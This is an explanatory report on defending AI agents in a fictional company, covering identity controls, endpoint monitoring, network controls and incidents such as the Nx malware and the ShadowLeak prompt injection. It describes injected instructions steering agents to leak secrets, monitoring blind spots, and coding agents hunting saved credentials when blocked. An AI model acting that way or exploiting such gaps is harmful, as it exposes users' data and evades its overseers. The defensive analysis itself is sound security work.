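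Other identity controls did help. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens, which the FBI says ended the attackers' access to Salesforce through the app. Narrow permissions also limited the damage at Google Workspace, Google's office suite. The attackers read email from a very small number of accounts there, and Larsen and colleagues say they could only have reached accounts whose owners had connected them to Drift. But revoking the tokens didn't disable the passwords and keys that the attackers had already copied from the data, so each affected company had to find and replace its own.

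Shorter-lived access tokens might not have helped much, because the attackers also took refresh tokens, which an application uses to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. Jones and colleagues say a token exchange typically won't produce a refresh token, except where the application has to keep working after the user has gone. An always-on chat agent may well need that exception. Demanding fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call, as the agencies advise, would be a better defence, unless the attackers had also stolen the key that produces the proof.

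No published account describes anyone tricking Drift's model. The same theft would have worked against any connected application with the same access, which supports the agencies' view that much of AI security is ordinary security.

### How many organisations lack these controls?

IBM's annual Cost of a Data Breach study suggests that many organisations haven't applied even basic identity controls to AI. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that about one in five organisations in the latest study had suffered an attack on an AI model or application, and that 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls. Across the whole study, only 40% of organisations used access controls on AI models and data.

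ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) explains that IBM's "proper" access controls are role-based access, where permissions depend on a person's job, and multi-factor login for the models themselves. Only 46% of organisations reported securing the non-human identities in their AI workflows. That figure may matter more for agents than the one for access controls, since multi-factor login doesn't stop an attacker from using a stolen token like Drift's.

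The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted 3,558 interviews at 602 organisations in 16 countries and regions for the study, which covers breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Every organisation had suffered a breach of some kind, so the study can't show how common these weaknesses are elsewhere. ComplexDiscovery notes that the sample wasn't random, that margins of error don't apply and that organisations reported on their own failings. IBM, which sells identity products, sponsored and analysed the research.

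The 92% should also be compared with the rate among organisations that had no AI incident. If 40% of all the organisations had access controls on AI, 60% did not. ComplexDiscovery reports that 21% had an AI incident, and 92% of that is about 19% of the whole sample. The remaining 41% must come from the 79% without an incident, so roughly half of them (41 ÷ 79) lacked access controls too. The gap between 92% and about half is large, but this calculation assumes that the 40% and 92% figures measure the same controls. Respondents whose AI had been attacked may also have judged their controls more harshly.

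The figures also don't establish that missing controls caused the breaches. According to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), the most common causes of AI breaches were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). Better identity controls would prevent some of these and only limit the damage from others. The share lacking proper controls fell to 92% from the 97% reported in IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025), but this may not be an improvement because each year's study uses a different set of organisations.

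### When every login is valid

If someone steals a token, revoking it solves at least part of the problem. A confused deputy is harder to deal with because a legitimate program is using its own credentials on behalf of the wrong party.

In the agencies' procurement scenario, for example, an attacker takes over a minor tool to misuse a purchasing agent's privileges. The organisation had granted those privileges broadly to avoid delays and reviewed them only once, at deployment.

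The procurement agent signs in to the contract system with its own valid credentials. The system confirms that the agent is allowed to edit contracts and accepts the change. The finance system accepts a payment in the same way. Both systems correctly verify the agent's identity and permissions, as they were designed to, but neither checks whether anyone at the company wanted the payment. The logs then record a trusted agent doing its normal work, which delays detection.

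Better identity controls would limit how far the attacker gets. If the agent could prepare payments but not approve them, the attack could produce only a draft payment. The agencies suggest splitting such work between agents with separate roles, such as one that reads and one that acts, and not allowing agents to change their own privileges.

Delegation would also help in some cases. Suppose the finance system accepted a payment only with a token showing that the agent was acting for an employee who may approve payments. An attacker working through the compromised tool at midnight would have no such employee to act for. But if the finance director were using the agent at the time, the attacker's request could go through with the director's rights. The token would be accurate in every field, and the log would show the director's name beside a payment the director knew nothing about.

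Checking permissions again at every request has a similar limit. It catches an agent that has lost access since the last check, but not one that misuses permissions it still has. Requiring a person to approve each payment could catch that misuse, but the person would be judging the payment, while the identity system would only confirm who approved it.

Identity controls can therefore limit the damage from a misled agent and cut off its access once someone notices, but they can't determine whether an authorised action serves the user. This applies to all three of Tarn's systems. The office assistant can open only the documents its user can open, but it can still send them to a stranger. The coding agent can use a developer's keys properly and still delete the wrong database. The customer-service agent can refund a real order that doesn't qualify, even with a perfectly scoped token.

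### NIST's work on agent identity

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST concept paper from February, proposed a project to show how existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE can work for agents. NIST also asked the industry how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do.

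The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a conference talk on 10 November. The entry still described the project as planned. NIST has also started a series of blog posts on the subject. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued for a strong identity foundation in August, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October.

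NIST is further along on tokens. In September, it finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). They cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). The guidelines are directly relevant to thefts like the one at Salesloft, but less so to confused deputies, which use genuine tokens they are authorised to hold.

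The agent project is to start with agents used inside companies, such as office assistants and coding agents. Booth and colleagues leave public-facing agents like Tarn's for possible later rounds. That is understandable, since a company has more control over its own staff and systems, but it postpones the cases where strangers can talk to the agent directly.

One of the project's proposed topics, tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from and using that record to decide what the agent may do, could narrow the confused-deputy problem. This looks more promising than asking the agent for its intent, because a misled model may give a misleading answer, whereas ordinary code can record that the last thing the agent read was an email from outside the company. A contract system could then refuse to release files to the agent until an employee confirmed the request. Choosing when to refuse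 would be hard, since Tarn's staff open outside emails all day.

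## What can endpoint controls see of an AI agent?

Only one of Tarn's three AI systems, the coding agent, runs on a laptop where the company can install endpoint controls. These controls can record much of what the agent does there, but usually not why the agent does it.

### How EDR works

An EDR product puts a sensor on each device. *The CISO Guide to Endpoint Control and Prevention (ECP)*, by the research firm softwareanalyst, lists the main events the sensor records: programs starting, files changing, and edits to the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. Sensors also log network connections and which program started which. If a spreadsheet opens a command shell and the shell downloads a program, EDR links these events, which look more suspicious together than separately.

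The product then analyses the events using rules and behavioural models. Rules match specific acts, such as a program other than the browser decrypting the browser's saved passwords. Behavioural models score how closely a series of events resembles an attack, so they can catch attacks that nobody has written a rule for, but they usually raise more false alarms. When a rule matches or the score is high enough, EDR can stop the program, quarantine a file or disconnect the device from the network.

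Both methods assume that intruders behave differently from legitimate users, which is less true of coding agents. In *When AI agents look like attackers*, the security company Sophos examined data its Windows sensors collected over seven days in June 2026 and found that agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex set off rules meant for intruders. According to The Hacker News (2026), the agents decrypted browser credentials, listed what was in Windows' credential store, downloaded files with built-in system tools and wrote to the startup folder. They weren't malicious, but agents try other approaches when something fails, so one that can't log in to a service may look for a saved login.

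Security teams could switch these rules off for agents, but an attacker working through an agent would then be exempt too. Elastic (2026), another security company, instead has a rule that rates an alert as critical if the program involved, or its direct parent, is an AI coding tool, because the activity could come from prompt injection or a tampered component. That is reasonable for a company with few agents, but Sophos's findings suggest that at a company with hundreds, it would rate a lot of ordinary work as critical.

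The extra alerts may already be a burden. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts rose 685% between February and June 2026, and that only 5.8% were genuine risks. The data appears to come from a single vendor, so other companies' figures may differ.

### One session of the coding agent

Suppose a Tarn developer asks the coding agent to fix a bug in the checkout page. The agent reads a setup guide in the project folder, installs a package (ready-made code from a public registry) and runs a shell command to test the fix. It then updates the bug report through a remote tool server, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

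| Step | What EDR records | The developer's own equivalent | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the guide | Often nothing, because logging every file read would produce too much data | Opening the guide in an editor | The developer's request and the text the agent read |
| Installs a package | The package manager starting, its downloads and any scripts it runs | Typing the same install command | Whether the developer or the guide named the package |
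| Runs a shell command | The shell, the command and the program that started it | Running the tests from the editor | The agent's tool call and what came just before it |
| Calls the tool server | A connection from the agent to an internet address | An editor plug-in contacting the same service | The tool's name, the data sent and the reply |

If the guide contained a hidden instruction to install a different package and paste a secret key into the bug report, EDR would record the same kinds of events, with only the package name changed. The key would travel over an encrypted connection to a server the agent is supposed to use.

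*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains why it is hard even to tell that an agent is running. It distinguishes a program's behaviour, such as the programs it starts and the timing of its connections, from its identity, meaning which software it is and which services it contacts. The paper calls two programs with the same behaviour but different identities "behavioural twins". One might be a script that asks a model what to do and runs the resulting commands, and the other the same script connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. A detector that looks only at behaviour cannot distinguish them, so it either misses the agent or flags the harmless script.

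Canale and Soulis tested this on one workstation with 12 simulated agents, three AI components and nine harmless workloads, repeating the test five times. Two simple behavioural rules flagged every harmless twin. Their own detector, which also checks whether a program is contacting a known AI service, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs. The test was small, and they acknowledge that a better behavioural detector might use other clues, such as how soon a command follows a model's reply.

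Knowing which service an agent contacts helps a company find agents it didn't approve, but it doesn't show whether an approved agent has started following a stranger's instructions. In the two versions of the Tarn session, the same agent reads different text but contacts the same model provider from the same laptop, so identity controls can't tell the two versions apart either.

### The Nx compromise

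Installing packages is risky even when nobody has tricked the agent. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. They had stolen the token that Nx used to publish packages, according to *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account for Nx. The malicious versions stayed up for four hours, at a time when Nx had about six million installs a week.

Once installed, the packages ran a script that collected passwords and keys and posted them publicly on GitHub, in the victims' own accounts. The script also looked for AI command-line tools from Anthropic, Google and Amazon and prompted them to find more files worth stealing. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked. GitGuardian (2025), which makes software for finding exposed credentials, counted 2,349 distinct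 secrets. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make private code repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 of these repositories, and GitGuardian counted 10,767.

The AI tools contributed less than the attention they received suggests. Wiz found at least one on about half of the victims' machines, and GitGuardian found one on a third. GitGuardian also found that the malware tried to use an AI tool on 366 systems but got the list of files it wanted on only 95. Wiz puts the success rate at under a quarter. Some tools refused the request, and others weren't set up properly. Wiz sampled about 20,000 files taken this way and found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets, so ordinary credential theft did most of the damage.

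EDR could have recorded a package manager starting a script and the script starting an AI tool. Few install scripts have a good reason to start an AI tool. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) advises companies to monitor developers' machines for unexpected child processes, which are programs started by another program. But once the AI tool was running, its search for files would have looked much like its normal work.

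Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations that the attack had affected, and the vast majority said Wiz's contact was their first sign of it. Wiz doesn't say how many of the affected machines had an EDR sensor, so this doesn't prove that EDR failed. The stolen data also often ended up in employees' own GitHub accounts, where company logs wouldn't show it.

### Managing the device and containing the agent

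Device management software, which lets a company apply settings to all its laptops at once, can also help find out which agents employees have installed. Canale and Soulis point out that an agent's configuration files list the tool servers it can use, even when the agent isn't running. Their detector reads these files in the user's profile but misses any that belong to a single project. Several vendors now sell similar inventory tools. The Hacker News' *Product Walkthrough* (2026) describes one from Bitdefender that covers AI assistants, tool servers and models running on Windows devices, and scores the risks in their settings.

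An application allow list lets only approved programs run. It can block an agent that is a separate application, but many agents run inside programs that developers need, such as a code editor. An agent can also be a few dozen lines of code that the Python interpreter runs. Canale and Soulis compared a commercial agent with a home-made one on the same workstation. The commercial agent left all six kinds of evidence they looked for, including installation records and a usage history. The home-made one left two: a connection to a model provider and a shell.

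In September, CrowdStrike (2026), a large EDR vendor, announced a more specific control that lets a company choose which supported types of agent may run on its devices. Neither this control nor an ordinary allow list would have helped much against the Nx malware, which arrived through a package manager that developers needed and used AI tools they had installed themselves.

A local sandbox is more useful in that situation because it limits what an agent can do, whoever gives the instructions. The operating system typically confines the agent, and every program it starts, to one project folder and a short list of internet addresses. The Nx case offers some evidence that a simple version of this can help. According to Wiz, almost a quarter of the malware's attempts to use Google's Gemini tool failed because the tool could, by default, only work in certain folders.

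The malware also started the AI tools with their approval prompts switched off. A restriction offers weak protection if any program can remove it when starting the agent, so it is better to have the operating system or device management software enforce it.

Daniel Vaughan's *When Your Agent Looks Like an Attacker* (2026) recommends the sandbox in OpenAI's Codex as a response to the behaviour that Sophos found. The sandbox should work well against some of that behaviour, since an agent that can't open the browser's files can't decrypt the passwords in them. It would do less in the Tarn session, because the guide is in the project folder and the agent needs to reach both the package registry and the tool server to do its job. If the secret key is also in that folder, a sandbox that allows the agent to work normally would still let the key be stolen.

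Containing an agent can also make it harder to monitor. The detector that Canale and Soulis built can't detect agents inside WSL 2, which runs Linux within Windows, and they also treat containers and virtual machines as out of its reach. A company that moves its coding agents into one of these environments should check whether its EDR sensor covers it, or collect records from inside.

### Recording prompts and tool calls

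*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to supply the missing context, which Uber had run for over ten months on more than 7,200 devices. Coding agents keep their own session histories on the laptop. Uber's sensor reads these every hour and reconstructs each session: the user's prompt, the agent's stated reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and the tool servers and packages available to it. If a user asks for a summary of a support ticket and the agent reads login keys and contacts a website, this record makes the mismatch obvious, whereas EDR would show only the actions.

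Two AI models then review the sessions. The first screens them quickly and sends anything doubtful to the second, which investigates, for example by reading a tool's source code. In a test of 302 tasks that Li and colleagues put together, the system caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. It did worst on attacks that abused an agent's permissions, catching one of five.

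The system did worse in Uber's daily operations than on the benchmark. Human reviewers judged 49% of the alerts they received to be false and 34% to be genuine threats. The other 17% were real but harmless, and most of those came from Uber's own security testers. Li and colleagues say many of the false alerts came from complicated sessions that the system escalated as a precaution. That is sensible, but a buyer shouldn't expect the benchmark's perfect record in practice. Even so, about one alert in three was genuine, compared with one in 17 for AI-related alerts generally, although the two figures come from different sources and may define an alert differently.

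An hourly review is also too slow to prevent a leak. Uber found that staff had exposed hundreds of credentials outside the company, often before anyone saw the alert. It responded with hooks, points where an agent pauses and passes its data to another program. That program can observe the data, change it or block the action. Uber's hook searches each prompt for text that looks like a password or key and, if it finds any, blocks the prompt before the agent receives it. Of 212 strings it flagged, 206 were real credentials. Li and colleagues don't report how many it missed, and they say simple pattern matching fails against attacks that can't be detected without understanding what a tool does.

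The records also create a privacy problem because prompts can contain anything a developer types or pastes. Uber removes secrets where it can and allows only security staff to see the records, but it keeps them for 13 months, which is a long time to hold a detailed account of how people work.

Another weakness of reading an agent's own history is that malware on the laptop might alter or delete it. *AgentSight* (2025) instead observes the agent from the operating system. It tracks every program the agent starts, links those actions to the agent's intent, and uses a language model to interpret the combined record.

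### What vendors added in 2026

In June 2026, Microsoft added two features for local agents to Defender for Endpoint, its EDR product. The first, which finds agents, recognised more than 20 types on Windows and macOS and identified details such as whether an agent approves its own actions, according to *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026). By October it recognised up to 60 types, according to *What Microsoft's Guardian Agents mean for your AI agents* (Owen, 2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report.

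The second feature inspects what the agent does. Microsoft uses hooks to check the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs and each tool response. In the Tarn session, the check on tool responses could catch the hidden instruction when the agent reads the guide, before it installs anything. Defender can block the action or only record it, and Microsoft recommends starting with recording.

At launch, this second feature supported only Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, far fewer agents than the first feature covered. Miller (2026), in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*, called the range "narrow but important". According to Microsoft's setup instructions, the preview required Windows devices that receive beta updates, and administrators had to deploy it with a script because the company's device management product had no built-in policy for it.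 The Nx malware ran only on macOS and Linux, so this protection wouldn't have been present on any machine the malware affected. Hooks also depend on the agent's developer providing them, and a home-made script is unlikely to have any.

CrowdStrike's *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* (July 2026) describes a similar approach, which uses Claude Code's hooks to check prompts and tool calls. Falcon Guardian, CrowdStrike's September release, connects those prompts and tool calls to the events that EDR records afterwards, which is close to the record needed for the Tarn session. It works only for supported agents, and some of the announced features weren't yet available.

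Vendors and their partners have an interest in making older products sound obsolete. In Alspach (2026), *SentinelOne's Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is 'Flying Blind'*, the product chief of an EDR company says that traditional EDR can't see activity inside agent platforms. The softwareanalyst guide says EDR is reaching an "architectural ceiling" and proposes a new product category to extend it. Its writers "partnered closely" with the main vendors in that category.

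They are right about the missing context, which Li and colleagues also found, but "flying blind" is an exaggeration. In one case Elastic describes, its sensor on a Mac recorded shells started by Claude Code opening a tunnel to the internet and installing a program that would keep running. An analyst could see plenty of activity, but the difficulty was that a trusted program had started processes that looked like an intruder's.

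Independent evidence on the new features is scarce. *EDR Detection Validation 2026*, from the testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, ran products against a 14-step attack and assessed how much noise they produced. It helps compare EDR products in general, but doesn't show whether they can recognise a hijacked agent. Uber's figures are more relevant, but they come from a test of its own system, not one that Tarn could buy from Microsoft or CrowdStrike.

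### Agents that run somewhere else

The office assistant runs on the vendor's machines, where Tarn can't install a sensor. EDR on an employee's laptop records only that a browser or office program connected to the vendor's service, which it does all day.

Tarn therefore depends on what the vendor chooses to share. In May 2026, CrowdStrike announced that it could bring in activity records from business versions of Claude through an interface that Anthropic provides. These records help an investigation, but a security product can block an action only if the vendor's system waits for its answer before proceeding. Microsoft allows this in Copilot Studio, its service for building custom agents. Before an agent uses a tool, CrowdStrike's product can receive the tool's name and inputs and tell Copilot Studio whether to proceed. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*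 describes a similar check by Defender. These checks cover agents that customers build. The vendor of a ready-made assistant like Tarn's would have to offer a similar check.

The customer-service agent runs in Tarn's own cloud account, so Tarn has more choice. If the agent's code runs on a server that Tarn manages, Tarn can install an ordinary sensor there. If the code runs in containers, which are isolated packages of software that can start and disappear within minutes, a sensor has to record their activity continuously, because there may be nothing left to examine later. Canale and Soulis found that their periodic scan caught only about one in three runs of an agent that ran on and off, even on a laptop that stayed on. With serverless functions, the cloud provider runs the code on request and manages the machine underneath, so Tarn can't install a normal sensor and needs monitoring designed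 for cloud workloads.

Where a sensor does fit, its results should be clearer for a customer-service agent than for the coding agent. A customer-service agent looks up orders and issues refunds, so it has no reason to open a shell or install a package. If it does either, something is probably wrong. But a customer who talks the agent into an undeserved refund causes neither event, because the agent calls the refund tool just as it does for legitimate customers.

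## What can network controls see of AI traffic?

A network control works on traffic that passes through a point the company manages, so it needs no sensor on the machine running the AI. It can usually see where traffic is going and how much there is, but it has to decrypt the traffic to read the contents. It can't see traffic that an AI provider's systems send from the provider's cloud to the rest of the internet.

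### Five controls and the questions they answer

Zero trust network access (ZTNA) controls who may connect to each application. CISA's *Modern Approaches to Network Access Security* (2024) contrasts it with the older virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel that can give a remote worker access to much of the company network. With ZTNA, a broker checks the user's identity, and can also check the device's state and location, before connecting the user to one application. The broker repeats the checks when the user requests a second application.

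Segmentation divides the internal network so that only certain systems can reach each other. With an outbound allow list, the firewall permits internet connections to listed addresses and blocks all others, which is called default deny.

A secure web gateway sits between staff and the web. It blocks sites by address or category, and can inspect what staff send and receive if it decrypts the traffic. A cloud access security broker (CASB) finds and controls the use of cloud services, either as a proxy or through the services' interfaces.

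| Control | Question it answers | Example at Tarn |
|---|---|---|
| ZTNA | Who may connect, and to which application? | A developer on a company laptop may open the code repository. |
| Segmentation | Which internal systems may connect to each other? | The customer-service agent may reach the order database but not payroll. |
| Outbound allow list | To which outside addresses? | The same agent may reach the model provider and the payment system. |
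| Secure web gateway | To which websites, and carrying what? | Staff may not upload files to an unapproved chatbot. |
| CASB | To which cloud services, under whose account, and carrying what? | Staff may use the office suite with a Tarn account but not a personal one. |

Vendors often sell these controls together as a cloud service called secure access service edge (SASE). A cloud access security broker (CASB) is the usual tool for finding AI services that nobody approved. *Evolution of Trust* (kmithilesh, 2026) says most organisations find 200 to 400 AI applications in use. kmithilesh gives no source for the figure and works for Netskope, which sells such tools.

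### One request, with and without decryption

When a Tarn employee pastes a supplier contract into a chatbot in a web browser, the browser opens a connection and normally sends the site's name unencrypted. The browser and site then agree on a key using Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects most web traffic. TLS encrypts everything after that, including the employee's account, the prompt and the reply. A proxy that doesn't decrypt the traffic can still record, for example, that the laptop sent 40 kilobytes to the chatbot at 10:14 and got a reply.

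To read the prompt, the proxy has to impersonate the chatbot to the browser. Microsoft describes how this works in Global Secure Access, its network security service. The employer first installs its own root certificate on every device, so that browsers trust certificates issued under it. When an employee opens the chatbot, the service generates a certificate for that site and sets up one encrypted connection with the browser and another with the real chatbot. The service can then read the request and apply the employer's rules. If no rule blocks the request, the service encrypts it again and sends it on.

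| | Without decryption | With decryption |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | The site's name | The full web address |
| Account | Unknown | Often, whether it is a company or personal account |
| Prompt | Its size and time | The text, and any attachment the product can read |
| Reply | The size and timing of each part | The text |
| Call to a remote tool | A connection to the tool's server | The tool's name and the data sent |

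The size and timing of encrypted traffic can reveal the topic of a chatbot conversation. TLS adds only a small, constant amount to a message's length, so an observer can easily work out its original size (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025, *Whisper Leak*). Chatbots also send replies a few words at a time, which produces a pattern of sizes and pauses. McDonald and Bar Or trained classifiers on traffic from 28 commercial models to distinguish questions about the legality of money laundering from 11,716 unrelated questions. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 5–20% of the target conversations without a false alarm, even if only one in 10,000 conversations was on that topic.

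Their sample is too small to establish that last part. Even if the classifier raised no false alarms on any of the 11,716 questions, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 3,900 (the 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size). At that rate, a method that catches at most one in five target conversations would also raise two or three false alarms in every 10,000 ordinary ones.

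In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified with 97.7% accuracy which of ten models had produced encrypted traffic, and with 76.7% accuracy which of six kinds of prompt the user had sent. Random guessing would score 10% and about 17%. But they ran the models on their own server, and their classifier only had to choose among categories it was trained on, whereas a company's network carries many other kinds of traffic.

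Both papers are about spying on users. A defender could use similar methods to notice unusual activity, but Tarn can't tell whether a prompt contains a supplier's prices just by knowing that it's probably a request for a summary.

### Where the view narrows

Some applications accept only particular certificates, a practice called certificate pinning. This protects them from impostors, but it also makes the connection fail when an inspecting proxy presents its own certificate. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions for Transport Layer Security inspection* advises companies to exempt these applications from inspection. For this and other reasons, Microsoft's service already exempts certain destinations, including Dropbox, Zoom and Microsoft Graph, an interface to data in Microsoft's cloud services.

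According to Check Point's *Bypass Rules for Certificate Pinning*, traffic that is exempt from inspection in the company's SASE product also skips its internet access rules, threat prevention and DLP. A Tarn administrator who adds an exemption to get a single application working could therefore turn off all of these controls for that traffic.

Personal devices usually lack the company's root certificate, and a phone on a mobile connection doesn't use Tarn's network. Tarn can use ZTNA to keep these devices out of its own applications, but it can't stop employees from using their own phones to ask a chatbot about work. Daily.Entra.News' *Configure Custom Headers*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists a proxy for browsers on devices where installing Microsoft's software is difficult. On an unmanaged device, the employee may have to enter the proxy's settings by hand, so this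 works better for cooperative staff than for careless ones.

AI features inside approved services are even harder for network controls to see. Microsoft's *Understanding implications when using network intermediation* "strongly advises" customers not to decrypt traffic to Microsoft 365, its office suite. It warns that many proxies break the live connection that the Copilot assistant needs, so users click the icon and nothing happens. It also argues that inspection adds little because the suite has its own threat detection and DLP. That argument is convenient for Microsoft, which sells those features, but breaking Copilot is still a real problem for customers.

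Microsoft is also moving its office services onto a small set of shared addresses. That simplifies firewall rules, but makes the address a poor indicator of whether an employee opened a document or asked the assistant to summarise it. Tarn would need the vendor's logs to tell the difference.

US government advice has become more cautious about decryption as well. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guide Helps Agencies Adopt SASE For Zero Trust* reports that CISA's guide of 24 June 2026 no longer recommends decryption universally, because it is complex and slows traffic. CISA suggests looking for suspicious patterns in encrypted traffic instead.

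Netskope's *CISA’s SASE Guidance Changes the TIC Compliance Calculus* (2026) objects that without decryption, an agency may know that 200 megabytes went to a Microsoft address but not that an employee uploaded sensitive files to a personal storage account. Netskope sells decryption, and its claim that skipping it "eliminates visibility" is too strong, since the destination and volume remain visible. But the example is good, and the problem is worse for AI because the risk in a prompt is mostly in its text. Tarn could reasonably compromise by decrypting traffic to the AI services that staff use in a browser, and exempting banking, healthcare and applications that break when decrypted.

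### Why ZTNA admits a manipulated agent

Tarn's coding agent reaches the internal code repository through ZTNA, using the developer's sign-in. Like other zero trust checks, ZTNA doesn't identify who prompted a request. If the agent follows hidden instructions in a project file to copy code from an unrelated project, the broker still allows the connection because the developer's sign-in is valid, the laptop is healthy and the developer may use the application.

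ZTNA still limits which systems the agent can reach. If the developer can't open the payroll system, neither can the agent. A VPN might have let the agent find the payroll server and try to get in.

Separate rules for people and agents would tighten the limit. Microsoft's web filtering now has a condition, still in preview, that applies a rule only to traffic it classifies as coming from an AI agent, according to Daily.Entra.News. Tarn could use it to let a developer visit a file-sharing site while blocking the agent. But the service treats traffic as a user's unless it recognises it as an agent's. A home-made agent, which is also the hardest kind for endpoint tools to detect, could therefore get the developer's wider access.

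### Blocking the way out

Network controls work best when they limit where an agent can send data. Tarn's customer-service agent needs to reach little beyond the model provider, the order database and the payment system. If a customer tricks it into sending order records to a website the customer runs, the model writes the request and the agent's code tries to open the connection. The firewall blocks the connection because the website isn't on its list of allowed addresses.

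The firewall doesn't process the prompt, so nothing the customer writes there can persuade it to make an exception. It also doesn't need to detect the attack, so rewording the instruction makes no difference. Few other controls on an agent depend so little on what the model does. As with a sandbox, though, the control only works if the agent can't change the rule.

Data can still leave through a permitted destination. The Nx malware posted stolen passwords and keys on GitHub, in the victims' own accounts. A software team can hardly block GitHub. Tarn's coding agent also needs a package registry and remote tool servers, and some of these accept data as well as supply it. Even the customer-service agent can leak data through the chat itself. If it includes another customer's address in a reply, the address leaves over the same connection as every legitimate answer.

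Rules based on accounts can narrow this gap. Microsoft's service can add a header, an extra line of information, to outgoing web requests. Services that support the header can use it to restrict which organisations' accounts people may sign in to. Daily.Entra.News mentions entries for Claude, GitHub, Slack and Dropbox. Such a restriction could stop an employee from putting a contract into a personal Claude account while still allowing the company's account. It would do less against malware like Nx's, which used the developers' accounts.

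Account rules may also conflict with the exemptions for pinned applications. Check Point warns that some of its default exemptions may cover domains it must inspect to enforce these rules.

### ShadowLeak

On 18 September 2025, the security company Radware (2025) announced a flaw it named ShadowLeak in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that gathers information from the web and from accounts the user has connected. If a user had connected a Gmail account, a single crafted email could make the agent send personal information from the inbox to an outside server, even if the user never opened the email.

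According to Radware's *ShadowLeak*, the company reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it resolved on 3 September. Radware describes a demonstration by its researchers, not a theft from real customers.

In ShadowLeak, the data went from Google to OpenAI's cloud, and from there to an outside server, without crossing the customer's network. In earlier demonstrations such as EchoLeak, data left through the user's device, where a web gateway might have stopped it. A company could have had a strict allow list and a proxy that decrypted all traffic on its network, and still have seen only an employee using ChatGPT during ShadowLeak.

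An outbound rule therefore has to be applied where the agent runs. OpenAI restricted which addresses ChatGPT could load images from on a user's screen, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses that Deep Research could open itself, and only OpenAI could add one. Customers could mainly choose which accounts to connect and whether an agent that reads email could also browse the web.

Tarn is in the same position with its office assistant, because the assistant runs in the vendor's cloud. Some vendors let customers apply their own network rules to agents running there. Microsoft's *Verify Global Secure Access Readiness for AI Workloads* lists an option to route traffic from Copilot Studio agents through Microsoft's gateway for inspection. Like the tool-call checks for Copilot Studio, this option doesn't cover a ready-made assistant such as Tarn's.

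### Prompt inspection and AI gateways

Vendors use the term "AI gateway" for two different products. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (2026) defines an AI gateway as software between an application and a model provider that handles routing, usage limits, logging and caching (storing answers for reuse). Many gateways also check who is making a request and filter its contents.

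Tarn could configure its customer-service agent to send every model request to such a gateway. The gateway could then read the prompts without any special certificates, because the agent is set up to connect to it. It could also hold the model provider's key, so the agent's server wouldn't need a copy. If the firewall let the agent's server reach only the gateway and not the model provider, the server couldn't bypass the checks by calling the model directly. But the gateway sees only what goes to and from the model, so it would miss refunds, which go to the payment system by another route.

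Microsoft uses the same name for a network product that inspects traffic between staff and AI services. Its Prompt Shield feature looks for injected instructions and blocks the prompt before it reaches the model. Microsoft advertises that it works across "any device, browser, or application", but the setup instructions for the preview require Windows devices registered with the company's directory. The same instructions list other limits:

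- It checks text prompts but not files.
- It works only with AI services that send prompts in JSON, a common data format, which excludes Google's Gemini.
- It cuts off prompts after 10,000 characters, or a few pages.
- It blocks further requests once it reaches its rate limit, which is safe but could interrupt people's work.

The lack of file checks matters most for indirect injection. If a recruiter uploaded a PDF of a CV containing a hidden instruction, Prompt Shield wouldn't check it. It also wouldn't see a malicious email that Tarn's office assistant reads inside the vendor's cloud.

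Prompt inspection also depends on decryption. Microsoft says all of its AI-specific network controls need TLS inspection, and that a company without it could have policies that "appear configured but are not enforcing". If a Tarn administrator followed Microsoft's separate advice not to decrypt Microsoft 365 traffic, these policies wouldn't protect the assistant in that traffic.

Daily.Entra.News lists two more recent additions that deal with agents. One is a firewall for Model Context Protocol traffic. It can allow or block particular tool servers and the kinds of request an agent makes to them. The other finds agents from their network traffic. Both could help with Tarn's coding agent, but neither would detect a tool that runs on the laptop unless the tool connected to the internet.

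### What laboratories have measured

Most of what is known about these products comes from the companies that sell them, but independent testers have begun to write methods for checking the products. SecureIQLab has a test plan from March, *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026), and NSS Labs has a method that covers eight areas, including resistance to prompt injection, prevention of data theft and the security of tool calls. As of early December, neither appears to have published results for prompt inspection in network products.

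NSS Labs also argues in a white paper that many companies' AI systems fail basic tests of their guardrails (Knowles, 2026, *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*). F5, AWS and Microsoft supported the paper. All three sell AI security products, so they benefit if buyers believe existing protection is poor.

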